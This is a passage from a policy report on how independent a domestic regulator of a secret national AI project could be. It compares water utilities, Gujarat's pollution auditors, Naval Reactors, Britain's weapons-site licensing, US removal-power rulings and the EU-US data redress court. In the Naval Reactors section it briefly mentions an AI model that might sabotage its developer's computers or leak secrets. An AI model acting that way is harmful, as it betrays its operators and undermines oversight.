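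The largest gap, in monitoring violations, is the most relevant to a treaty. A well-run utility can exceed a contaminant limit because its river is dirty, but its own managers are responsible for sampling and reporting the results. Konisky and Teodoro therefore think monitoring violations are probably the better measure of how ownership affects compliance. A government that must declare its training runs would have a similar duty to measure and report.

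Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap by arguing that public managers find it harder to fund compliance and have less to lose by breaking the rules. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade elected officials to raise charges or taxes. A public agency also has no competitors to lose customers to, regulators are less likely to punish it, and its appeals to courts or politicians succeed more often. Regulators know that the public pays the fine, and they can't threaten to close the only water supplier in town. The penalty figures only partly support this explanation, because only the difference in fines is hard to attribute to chance.

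An earlier paper, Davies and Probst's *Regulating Government*, found that public bodies made up two-thirds of the major facilities in serious breach of the Clean Water Act. But cities own most of the country's sewage plants, so public bodies would make up a large share of the violators even if they behaved no worse than companies. Davies and Probst also complained that poor data made it hard to compare the two sectors.

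All the facilities that Konisky and Teodoro studied had an outside regulator, so their study tests the effect of ownership and can't show whether self-regulation is worse than external regulation. It does suggest that external regulation works less well on governments than on companies. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and only 15 of the power plants and 49 of the hospitals were federal. A national AI project would have far more political protection than a city waterworks, so the gap between regulating governments and regulating companies could be larger in its case.

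In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said privatisation "could be a solution", but he also suggested giving public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

A checker can also lose independence by taking money from the organisation it checks. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

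Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire outside auditors, who measure their emissions in three seasons each year and report to the regulator. The rules included sensible safeguards: audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Many factories paid less for a report than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

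In two industrial regions, the experiment covered all 473 factories that had to use private audit firms. The researchers randomly chose half of the factories in each region for a new arrangement. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor and used a central fund to pay the auditor a flat fee high enough to cover the work. Every reading had a 20% chance of a backcheck, in which engineers from an independent agency arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same place. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the backchecks.

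The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of the other factories, where the old system continued. In 29% of the audits there, the auditor reported a reading below the legal limit when the true reading was above it. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a spotless result. Under the new arrangement, such false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

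Factories under the new arrangement responded by cutting their pollution, which about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator already reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

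The experiment tests whether a checker reports more honestly when someone other than the checked party chooses it, pays it and rechecks its work. Factories were randomly assigned to the new arrangement, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the ownership study. But the changes were introduced together, so the researchers could not tell how much each contributed. They found some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

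Both studies depend on outsiders being able to find out what a facility did. Konisky and Teodoro could count only the violations that regulators had recorded, and Duflo and colleagues could identify false reports because a second team could visit the same chimney. A second team can't visit a data centre that a government has hidden. Neither study included a facility that could turn inspectors away by citing national security. Averages across hundreds or thousands of facilities are also a poor guide to a single secret program, where one serious breach might matter more than years of good conduct.

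### The US Navy's reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint program of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is a serious counterexample to the claim that self-checking fails. It designs, builds, tests, runs and disposes of the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, and it selects and trains their operators. A 1982 executive order, which Congress later made law, lets the program set and enforce its own safety standards. Neither the Nuclear Regulatory Commission nor the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has authority over it.

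At the end of 2024, the program had 97 reactors and more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience, according to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). If none of those years included a serious reactor accident, the statistical method that gave the AEC's consultants a limit of 1 in 500 in the 1960s would now give about 1 in 2,500 per reactor-year.

Most of this record comes from the program itself, but outsiders have tested part of it. After allegations of unsafe conditions at the Knolls laboratory in New York, a House subcommittee requested an investigation. GAO (1991) invited more than 4,000 Knolls workers to report problems, took its own air samples and reviewed over 1,700 incident reports from the program's land-based training reactors. It found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel and no basis for the allegations. GAO had testified many times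 about failures elsewhere in the DOE, but this time it told Congress it was pleased to discuss "a positive program". The Naval Reactors Historical Association, a private group, quotes this testimony.

The program tries to find small faults before they cause large ones. Between 1988 and 1990, its field offices carried out 919 formal audits of safety, health and environmental work at the laboratories and training reactors. In one month at the Idaho site, inspectors recorded 199 faults in radiation control. Nearly all were minor, and the contractor had corrected every one. At Knolls, officials watched two reactors for three hours each week, sometimes without warning, and for 36 hours straight once a quarter.

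The program also gives a few people clear responsibility for a long time. One director leads both the Navy and DOE sides for eight years, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the program for more than three decades, said of responsibility, "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished." The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) credits this principle for much of the program's record.

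Naval Reactors always had some outside oversight. By 1991 federal and state environmental agencies were inspecting its sites, and New York had found nothing reportable in 24 inspections of Knolls and a nearby reactor site. The program also voluntarily asked the NRC to review reactor designs and acted on some of the comments. Naval Reactors' record was worse on waste than on reactors. In 1990 Pennsylvania cited its Bettis laboratory for groundwater pollution from past dumping.

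The comparison with the weapons plants suggests that the lack of an outside regulator doesn't fully explain their failures. Both programs belonged partly or wholly to the same department, worked in secret and relied on large contractors. But a reactor accident at sea would endanger the Navy's own crew and ship. The Navy could also lose access to harbours in the more than 50 countries and dependencies that admit its nuclear ships. At Hanford and Fernald, much of the harm fell on neighbours who didn't know about it, and production continued.

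This difference also limits what a national AI project can learn from Naval Reactors. Safety helps the Navy do its job, so the program has a strong reason to find its own faults. An AI project would have a similar reason to look for a model that might sabotage its computers or leak its secrets. But a treaty's cap on training would stop the project from doing something it wanted to do, and Naval Reactors has never had to enforce a rule like that against itself.

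The Navy's reactors are also easier to police than frontier AI. The Navy runs many similar reactors for decades, so its inspectors know what normal operation looks like and can write detailed procedures. A frontier AI project might replace its main model every few months, and its inspectors would often be looking for behaviour nobody had seen before. It may also be hard to copy a culture that one unusually demanding man spent decades building.

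Naval Reactors' good safety record did not prevent suspicion, either. GAO found that the program had not routinely used secrecy to hide embarrassing problems, but believed that the amount of secret information had contributed to public mistrust. In April 2026 the program's director, Admiral Bill Houston, told a Senate subcommittee that "transparent regulatory oversight" strengthens trust in the program. But the public still depends on the program for most of what it knows about that oversight.

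### Britain's licensed weapons sites

Britain has done roughly what Hazel O'Leary proposed for the United States in 1996. Its civil nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), also licenses the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes and maintains the country's nuclear warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield. Both sites have operated under civil licences since 1997. The Ministry of Defence took full ownership of AWE in 2021, so ONR, a public regulator, now has binding powers over a government-owned company.

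The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, *Regulation of Great Britain's Defence Nuclear Programme*, lists seven licensed defence sites, including a dockyard at Plymouth and the submarine-building yard at Barrow.

The licence requires AWE to get ONR's agreement before making certain changes, a power the DNFSB has never had. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Assessment of the Atomic Weapons Establishment's Site Safety Justification for Aldermaston* (2022) describes how AWE's plan for a new safety case covering the whole site included a point at which AWE had to stop until ONR agreed. ONR can also serve formal notices requiring improvements by a deadline. Newbury Today's *AWE served with two improvement notices by nuclear watchdog* reports that ONR did so at both sites because AWE had poor control over changes to its safety paperwork, although the fault posed no immediate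 danger.

ONR manages secrecy by using inspectors with security clearances, who can examine work that the public can't, and by deciding on licences without the contested public hearings that worried the DNFSB in 1998. It still publishes a good deal about its oversight. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *AWE* (2025) gives the dates of five inspections over six months and summarises ONR's work at the two sites.

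The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) placed the Atomic Weapons Establishment's (AWE) Aldermaston site under closer supervision in 2013 because of its ageing buildings and delays in replacing them. It returned the site to routine attention only in March 2025, after AWE had improved its maintenance and management, according to ONR's *Nuclear site returns to routine regulatory attention after safety improvements* (2025). ONR kept up the pressure and told the public about it while Britain continued to maintain its warheads, so secret weapons work can have an outside regulator with binding powers, at least for safety. A critic could still call 12 years of extra supervision a sign of weakness, since a private company might have faced harsher treatment.

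The British arrangement has large gaps. The Ministry of Defence still checks itself on the transport of defence nuclear material (Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, 2021), submarine reactors at sea, and bases it runs directly, such as Faslane in Scotland. Its own Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which takes its authority from the defence secretary, covers all three. ONR inspectors check whether a building is safe for workers and neighbours, but ONR has no role in certifying that Britain keeps its arms control treaties.

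Some of the gaps may soon close. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a review of civil and defence regulation for the prime minister, proposed reforms to cut delays and costs, and the government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026. The government has also promised to merge the defence regulator into ONR. The merger should begin by autumn 2026 and finish by the end of 2028, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. In early September, an ONR article in Innovation News Network, *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), still described the merger as a commitment.

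The merger would put much of the ministry's self-regulation under an outside agency. But the government also plans a law that would let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth. ONR might then have to weigh the safety of a warhead factory against the country's need for warheads, the kind of choice that Congress took away from American reactor regulators in 1974.

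## What makes a domestic regulator independent, and how independence is lost

Britain plans to pass a law changing what its nuclear regulator must take into account, but a government that wants a weaker regulator can often get one without new legislation. It can leave seats empty, answer the regulator's requests late or hold back money, all without changing the regulator's legal powers.

A regulator's functional independence has at least seven parts. Each protects against a particular kind of pressure, but a government can get around any of them without changing the law.

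| Part | What it protects against | How a government can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A project's leaders choosing a friendly inspector | Nominate nobody, or install a temporary chief who wants the permanent job |
| Removal | Dismissal for an unwelcome finding | Dismiss the official anyway and let the lawsuit outlast the term |
| Budget | Cuts aimed at one investigation | Release money late, or forbid spending on one activity |
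| Access to information | The project deciding what the regulator sees | Delay answers, restrict clearances or classify the files |
| Power to publish | Officials burying a finding | Classify the report or keep it in review |
| Power to stop the program | The project ignoring advice | Grant a security exemption, or move the work to an agency that regulates itself |
| Right to go to court | Defiance of a binding order | Let the government's own lawyers decide whether to sue |

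The parts of independence depend on each other. An inspectorate that can halt a training run but can't read the logs will not know when to halt it. If it can read the logs but can't publish its findings, only the officials it is criticising will see them. The threat of removal affects how inspectors use all these powers, because inspectors who might lose their jobs over a finding will think about that before they demand a document or sign an order.

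Leaving seats empty is the least politically risky way to weaken a regulator, since nobody has to defend a nomination that never happened. The DNFSB lost its quorum through unfilled vacancies, and the US privacy oversight board lost its quorum through dismissals in January 2025. Delaying responses to the regulator is nearly as safe, because it avoids a formal refusal that the regulator could take to Congress. Outsiders have more trouble judging whether classification is justified, since many of the secrets are genuine. A national AI project would have good reason to limit who could see a new model's files, and the same limit could keep out an inspector.

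### Trump v. Slaughter

From 1935, Congress had one strong way to protect American regulators, which was to create a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for stated reasons. The Supreme Court removed most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026.

The case began in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC's statute has the same for-cause clause as the NRC's, but Trump did not allege neglect of duty or any other ground listed in the clause. He told the two commissioners that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

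Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and makes him responsible for carrying out the laws. No president can do this alone, so other officials act for him. Roberts reasoned that a president who answers for their work must be able to remove those he no longer trusts. For historical support, he relied mainly on a 1789 debate in the first Congress and on *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 ruling about a postmaster in Oregon.

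The main obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 case in which the Court upheld FTC commissioners' protection from being fired without cause. The Court had described the commission's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and held that it exercised no executive power. Later rulings undermined this description. By 2026 the Court considered an agency to be exercising executive power when it wrote binding rules, decided cases against companies internally, or sued on the government's behalf. The FTC does all three. Roberts wrote that if anything was left of *Humphrey's*, the Court now overruled it.

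Roberts also argued that independence does not free a regulator from politics. A commission that the president can't control tends to depend more on Congress, and voters no longer know whom to blame for its decisions. The AEC's history gives this argument some support, since its commissioners had for-cause protection but still cleared their letter on the Brookhaven study with Representative Holifield. But the argument is weaker for a secret government project, because voters can't blame a president for a breach that both the project and its regulator have hidden from them.

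Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She noted that no clause of the Constitution specifically addresses removal, that early American leaders disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. The ABA Journal quotes her prediction that "chaos will follow". It also quotes Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger, who was struck by how broad the majority's language was.

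As a result, Congress probably can't protect a commissioner who gives binding orders to an AI developer from being fired over an order the president dislikes. The ruling covers only the FTC, but the NRC also writes rules and enforces them against companies, so its commissioners' protection is unlikely to survive. The NRC would probably keep its powers, because in earlier cases of this kind the Court struck out the removal clause and left the rest of the law in place. That gives the president control of everything Congress had entrusted to the commission. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but asked whether Congress would have delegated so much power if it had expected the president to control it.

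The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), written by Congress's policy analysts, lists what lawmakers can still do. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee. Congress can require a quorum, a supermajority vote or a public procedure before an agency acts. It can also take back powers it has delegated, though Justice Gorsuch thought a president would probably veto such a bill.

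Quorum and supermajority rules can only block decisions, so their value depends on what happens when the regulator does nothing. Suppose a law forbids any training run above a certain size until four of five commissioners approve it. If the president dismisses two sceptics, only three commissioners remain, and the run can't lawfully start. If the law instead allows the run unless four commissioners vote to stop it, the same dismissals leave too few commissioners to stop it.

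The Court left some officials for later cases, including judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court. It also did not directly address "inferior officers", who work under a superior other than the president. The safety chief of a national AI project might be one. Congress might still be able to protect that person from dismissal, but their superior could well be the person running the project.

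### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court protected the governors of one agency, the Federal Reserve, which is the American central bank. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over an accusation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents. The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. It did not decide whether the accusation was true or serious enough to justify dismissal.

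The ruling explains what removal protection needs to work. Courts can review the president's reasons for removing a governor, since otherwise he could call anything a cause. The reason must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Before deciding, the president must tell the governor what the evidence is and allow a response. A judge can also keep the governor in office during the case, so that a president can't win just because the case takes years.

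Roberts explained why the Federal Reserve may have this protection when the FTC may not by turning to the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. The government owned part of the first bank, but the bank's directors answered only to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the bank, feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin its credit. The Court concluded that the Federal Reserve follows in this tradition and needs both to be independent and to look independent.

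Hamilton's reasoning would suit a regulator that certifies compliance with an AI treaty, because a foreign rival, like a lender, has to trust an institution whose internal decisions it can't see. But the Court relied on the Federal Reserve's historical predecessors as well as its purpose, and an AI regulator has no predecessor from the 1790s. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may look for such precedents when it considers other agencies.

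The exception may also be fragile. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, and only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. Sotomayor, who supported the result in *Cook*, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The NRC lost much of its independence before the Court ruled. The White House's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), an executive order Trump signed that February, applies to "so-called independent agencies". These agencies must send significant rules to a White House office before publishing them, clear their strategic plans with the president's budget office and appoint a White House liaison. The budget office can also change how it releases their money for each activity and, where the law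 allows, forbid spending on a particular one. A regulator could therefore keep its whole budget but be barred from spending any of it on inspecting a particular site. The order's stated reason is that officials with great power should answer to a president the people elected.

In May, the White House issued a second order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). According to the order, 133 reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. It blames the NRC for charging applicants by the hour and for guarding against remote risks without considering the harms of doing so, such as pollution from other fuels. It also argues that industries such as AI need the electricity.

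Other causes, such as weak demand, explain part of this gap. Still, Congress had made a milder version of the same complaint in its 2024 law on the NRC's mission. Executive Order 14300 sets an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor, calls for staff cuts and gives the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* tracks the rewrite.

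The order also says the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power". This goes beyond the 2024 law and is closer to the promotional role that Congress separated from regulation in 1974.

In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. Hanson was the first commissioner to be fired since the agency opened in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The email dismissing him gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). The American Nuclear Society (2025), whose members include many of the industry's engineers, warned that arbitrary dismissals would create uncertainty and could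 delay the new reactors Trump wanted.

The administration also found a way to approve reactors without the NRC. The DOE still regulates most of its own reactors, and in May 2025 Trump told it to approve at least three experimental ones, with the goal of starting three by 4 July 2026. Private companies are building these reactors, some outside the department's laboratories, but the department regulates them as its own.

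DOE can change its safety orders without asking for public comment. In late 2025 its officials rewrote the orders for these reactors and shared the new versions with the companies but not with the public. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) compared the new orders with the old ones and found that the department had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. One 23-page order replaced seven security directives totaling more than 500 pages. The old rules prohibited radioactive discharges into public sewers, with limited exceptions, while under the new ones such discharges "should be avoided".

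The department replied that it had removed only unnecessary burdens and had shared early copies with companies as part of an "iterative effort", but the copies NPR saw had "Approved" on their covers. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office until 2024, agreed that one abandoned principle, keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, was worth reconsidering. But she thought the public should have been able to discuss the changes, and Hanson said that relaxing standards in secret was a poor way to build trust.

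About 40 experts, roughly a dozen of them on loan from the NRC, were using the new orders to review 11 designs. Each company also had a "Concierge Team" that worked to speed up its application and reported directly to the energy secretary. The department says the team has no authority over the safety reviewers, but it may not need any to influence them, since they know it reports to the secretary.

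In February 2026 the department excluded advanced reactors from major environmental review requirements, which had typically included a public assessment of possible accidents (NPR, 2026). By the end of that month it had posted the rewritten orders online (NPR, *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*, 2026). Press coverage and a freedom-of-information request could expose the rules only after the department had begun to use them.

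DOE's decisions can now also help a company obtain a commercial licence. In his May order, Trump told the NRC not to revisit risks that DOE or the Pentagon had already addressed when testing a design. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule for the "direct leveraging" of these earlier approvals. The rule is more cautious than the order. According to the agency's announcement, published in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one. The NRC also considered 136 public comments before finishing the rule, whereas DOE had skipped this step for its orders.

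Even a fully independent NRC would have had no authority over DOE's experimental reactors. A government could avoid a strong AI regulator in the same way if the regulator covered only private companies. Officials could sign a contract that made a company's next training run part of a national project.

### Why one agency can rarely sue another

When a company ignores a regulator's order, the regulator can ask a court to enforce it. This rarely works against another part of the executive branch. Federal judges can decide only real disputes between opposing parties, and two agencies under the same president usually count as one party. The Justice Department also controls most of the government's litigation, so the attorney general would be responsible for the lawyers on both sides.

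President Carter's 1979 executive order can limit independence in another way. It requires agencies whose heads serve at the president's pleasure to take their legal disputes to the attorney general before going to court. *Slaughter* probably adds many commissions to this group. Trump's February 2025 order goes further by making the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all executive branch employees. In the invented case of the oversized training run, the attorney general could decide that repeated work does not count towards the treaty's cap. The regulator's lawyers would then need permission to argue the opposite in court as the position of the United States.

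Courts have made exceptions and heard disputes between parts of the federal government, mostly involving bodies with some distance from the president. In 1949 the Supreme Court let the government challenge an Interstate Commerce Commission decision about railway charges. In 1974 a special prosecutor won a court order for President Nixon's tapes, partly because a Justice Department regulation gave him the authority to seek them. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Tennessee Valley Authority, which has its own lawyers, contest an EPA order about its coal plants. After *Slaughter*, a regulator in a similar position might still have the right to sue, but the president could dismiss its leaders for suing.

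The hazardous-waste law avoids part of this problem by letting states fine federal agencies, because the president can't dismiss a state governor. This would be harder to apply to a training run, which gives a state inspector nothing as visible as a leaking drum to find.

### Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

If the president can control any regulator that gives binding orders, Congress could rely on bodies that only investigate. Most federal departments have an inspector general, who audits programs, can demand documents, and reports to both the department's head and Congress. Inspectors general work inside the department, so they can discover problems that an outside agency would miss. But they can't order a program to stop. The defense secretary can also block an audit of sensitive military or intelligence work on national security grounds, though Congress must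 then be told. A secret AI project at the Pentagon could easily fall under this rule.

The president can also dismiss inspectors general. The law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so, including those at the Departments of Defense and Energy. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials, because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again.

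The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better protected because it works for Congress. The president can't dismiss its head, the comptroller general, who serves a single 15-year term. GAO could therefore criticise the DOE's self-regulation for years.

But the same arrangement prevents GAO from giving orders. In 1985 Congress passed a deficit-reduction law that let the comptroller general determine spending cuts the president then had to make. The Supreme Court struck down this power the next year in *Bowsher v. Synar*. Congress can remove the comptroller general, and the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. After *Slaughter*, an official who can bind a government AI project will probably have to be someone the president can dismiss, while an official who answers to Congress can only investigate and report.

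*Slaughter* leaves the second option open, since Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". An AI office modelled on GAO could therefore have technical staff with security clearances, a director with a long term and a duty to report to Congress. It would still have trouble getting information. GAO can sue for records, but not for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence, and the White House can block other suits by certifying that disclosure would seriously harm the government's work. When GAO sued for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force in 2002, a judge dismissed the case and GAO did not appeal.

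### Courts and advisory bodies

Ordinary federal judges have the strongest protection from dismissal, since they serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them. They have also forced nuclear agencies to change, including the AEC in the Calvert Cliffs case and the DOE over its mercury pollution at Oak Ridge. But in both cases outsiders knew about the plant and could show how it affected them. A court can't start an investigation itself, and few people could show that a secret training run had harmed them.

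A plaintiff who suspects a violation may still lose if the government keeps the relevant facts secret. In the late 1970s, opponents of a Navy weapons depot in Hawaii sued to make the Navy study the environmental risks of storing nuclear weapons there. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store them. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that judges therefore could not examine whether the Navy had complied with the environmental law.

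Congress could try to involve judges earlier by requiring a court to approve large training runs before they begin. It could resemble the special court of federal judges that has met in secret since 1978 to approve surveillance for foreign intelligence. The new court would normally hear only from the government and would need its own technical experts to question the government's claims. It is also unclear whether the Constitution would let judges make a decision so much like granting a licence.

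An advisory body would face fewer constitutional objections. If the body exercises no executive power, Congress may still be able to protect the members from dismissal. Their advice can also have influence if the law requires the government to ask for it and publish it, as Congress required in 1957 for the committee of experts that reviews reactors.

That committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, still exists, but in May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that limits the committee's reviews to issues significant for safety, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, and its members'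 limited time may well be better spent on unfamiliar designs than on routine ones. But the NRC, which receives the committee's advice, now has more say over which questions the committee considers.

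## Domestic watchdogs created to reassure foreign governments

The United States created the Data Protection Review Court (DPRC) in 2022 mainly to satisfy foreigners, whereas reactor inspectors and congressional auditors mostly have to satisfy people in their own country. The court hears complaints from Europeans who suspect that American intelligence agencies have handled their personal data unlawfully.

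It is the closest precedent for a body that would certify a national AI project to other countries. In both cases, the work is secret, the government doing it has promised to respect certain limits, and foreigners can't inspect it. But with the existing body, the foreigners are allies who share intelligence with the United States and want to keep trading with it.

The European Union has leverage because it restricts where companies may send its residents' data. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that a country's data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own, it can issue an adequacy decision, which lets companies transfer data there without further permission. EU courts can annul that decision, so they can rule on whether an American watchdog is independent enough.

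### Schrems II and the ombudsperson

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from large American internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's transfers of his data, and in 2015 the EU's highest court annulled the first adequacy decision for the United States. In 2016 the Commission adopted a second one, known as Privacy Shield. As part of the deal, a senior State Department official became an ombudsperson for European complaints about surveillance.

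The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) annulled Privacy Shield in July 2020, in *Schrems II*. It found that American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was inadequate. The secretary of state appointed the ombudsperson, who had no special protection against dismissal and so was not independent of the executive. The court also saw no sign that the ombudsperson could make decisions binding on the intelligence services. The US government had promised that the services would correct any violation the ombudsperson found, but the promise came with no legal safeguards that a complainant could rely on.

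The European judges examined how the United States had designed the ombudsperson's office, and did not find that the ombudsperson had mishandled a complaint or given in to pressure. They looked at the design because they had no record of American surveillance comparable to the one in the whaling case, where the International Court of Justice could examine what Japan's programme had done.

### Executive Order 14086 and the Data Protection Review Court

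President Biden responded to the judgment in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which limits electronic surveillance to listed purposes and requires it to be necessary and proportionate. At the same time, the attorney general issued a regulation creating the DPRC.

A European first complains to a national data protection authority, which passes the complaint to Washington. A civil liberties officer in the office of the director of national intelligence investigates and can order a remedy. The complainant can then ask the Data Protection Review Court (DPRC) to review the result, without having to prove that any agency collected their data. Three judges examine the classified record, and a security-cleared advocate represents the complainant's interests.

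| | Ombudsperson, 2016 | DPRC, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who serves | A senior State Department official | Judges from outside the government, on fixed renewable terms |
| Who appoints them | The secretary of state | The attorney general, after consulting others including a privacy board |
| Protection from dismissal | None | Dismissal only for causes such as misconduct or incapacity |
| Power over intelligence agencies | No binding power | Binding decisions |
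| What the complainant learns | A standard reply, whether or not there was a violation | A standard reply, whether or not there was a violation |

The changes closely address the court's objections. Lawfare notes that the Commission presents the DPRC as an improvement on the ombudsperson because of its members' tenure and its binding decisions. But secrecy still prevents complainants from learning whether they won, so Europeans have to judge the DPRC mainly by its rules.

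Three law professors and lawyers had suggested a design of this kind in early 2022. *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* (Christakis, Propp and Swire, 2026) explains that ordinary federal courts could not do the job because they hear only people who can show a concrete injury, which is very hard for someone who doesn't know whether they were under surveillance. A court created by Congress would almost certainly have faced lawsuits over the president's power to remove its judges. The government instead limited itself through an order and a regulation.

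American law gives such self-imposed limits some force. In the case over President Nixon's tapes, the Supreme Court held that the regulation governing the special prosecutor bound the executive branch while it was in effect. Christakis and colleagues argue that the government must follow a public procedure and give reasons if it wants to repeal the DPRC's regulation.

The history of the Nixon case is less reassuring. Under an earlier version of the regulation, the first special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, could lose his job only for "extraordinary improprieties". Nixon had him dismissed anyway in October 1973, and the Justice Department abolished the regulation within days. A judge later ruled the dismissal illegal, but Cox did not return. His successor won the tapes under a new regulation, issued after a public outcry. The Justice Department also issued the DPRC's regulation without first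 inviting public comment, so a later attorney general might claim the right to repeal it just as quickly.

The EU deters presidents from revoking these safeguards in a way that American law does not. The Commission made its third adequacy decision, adopted in July 2023, conditional on the safeguards remaining in place. If a president revoked them, American companies could lose their easiest way to receive European data. A treaty partner could similarly make its own restraint conditional on the other government keeping its domestic AI inspectorate.

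### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The European arrangement also relied on an older body, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which Congress created in 2004 and made an independent agency in 2007. The board has five seats. Its members review counterterrorism programs, including secret ones, and advise the president and Congress. Biden's order has the attorney general consult the board before appointing DPRC judges. It also encourages the board to review each year how well the complaints system works and whether agencies obey the DPRC's decisions.

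The Commission finished its first review of the arrangement in October 2024 and concluded that the United States had put all the main elements in place, including an independent complaints system, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*.

Three months later, President Trump told the board's three Democratic members to resign. Fortune (2025) reported that one seat was already empty, so their departure would leave one Republican on a board that needs three members to function. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, accused Trump of "kneecapping" one of the few independent watchdogs that could warn Congress about surveillance abuses. The members didn't resign, and Trump dismissed them.

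Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025, a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* that their dismissals were unlawful, and ordered that LeBlanc could serve until January 2028 unless the president had cause to remove him.

An appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, suspended that ruling on 1 July. Its order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) notes that the board's statute does not explicitly restrict removal. Courts have occasionally inferred such a restriction for officials who decide cases, but the board only analyses and advises. The two members argued that their removal would leave the board unable to do its job, but this did not persuade the judges. To protect members of an advisory body from removal, Congress has to write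 the protection into the law.

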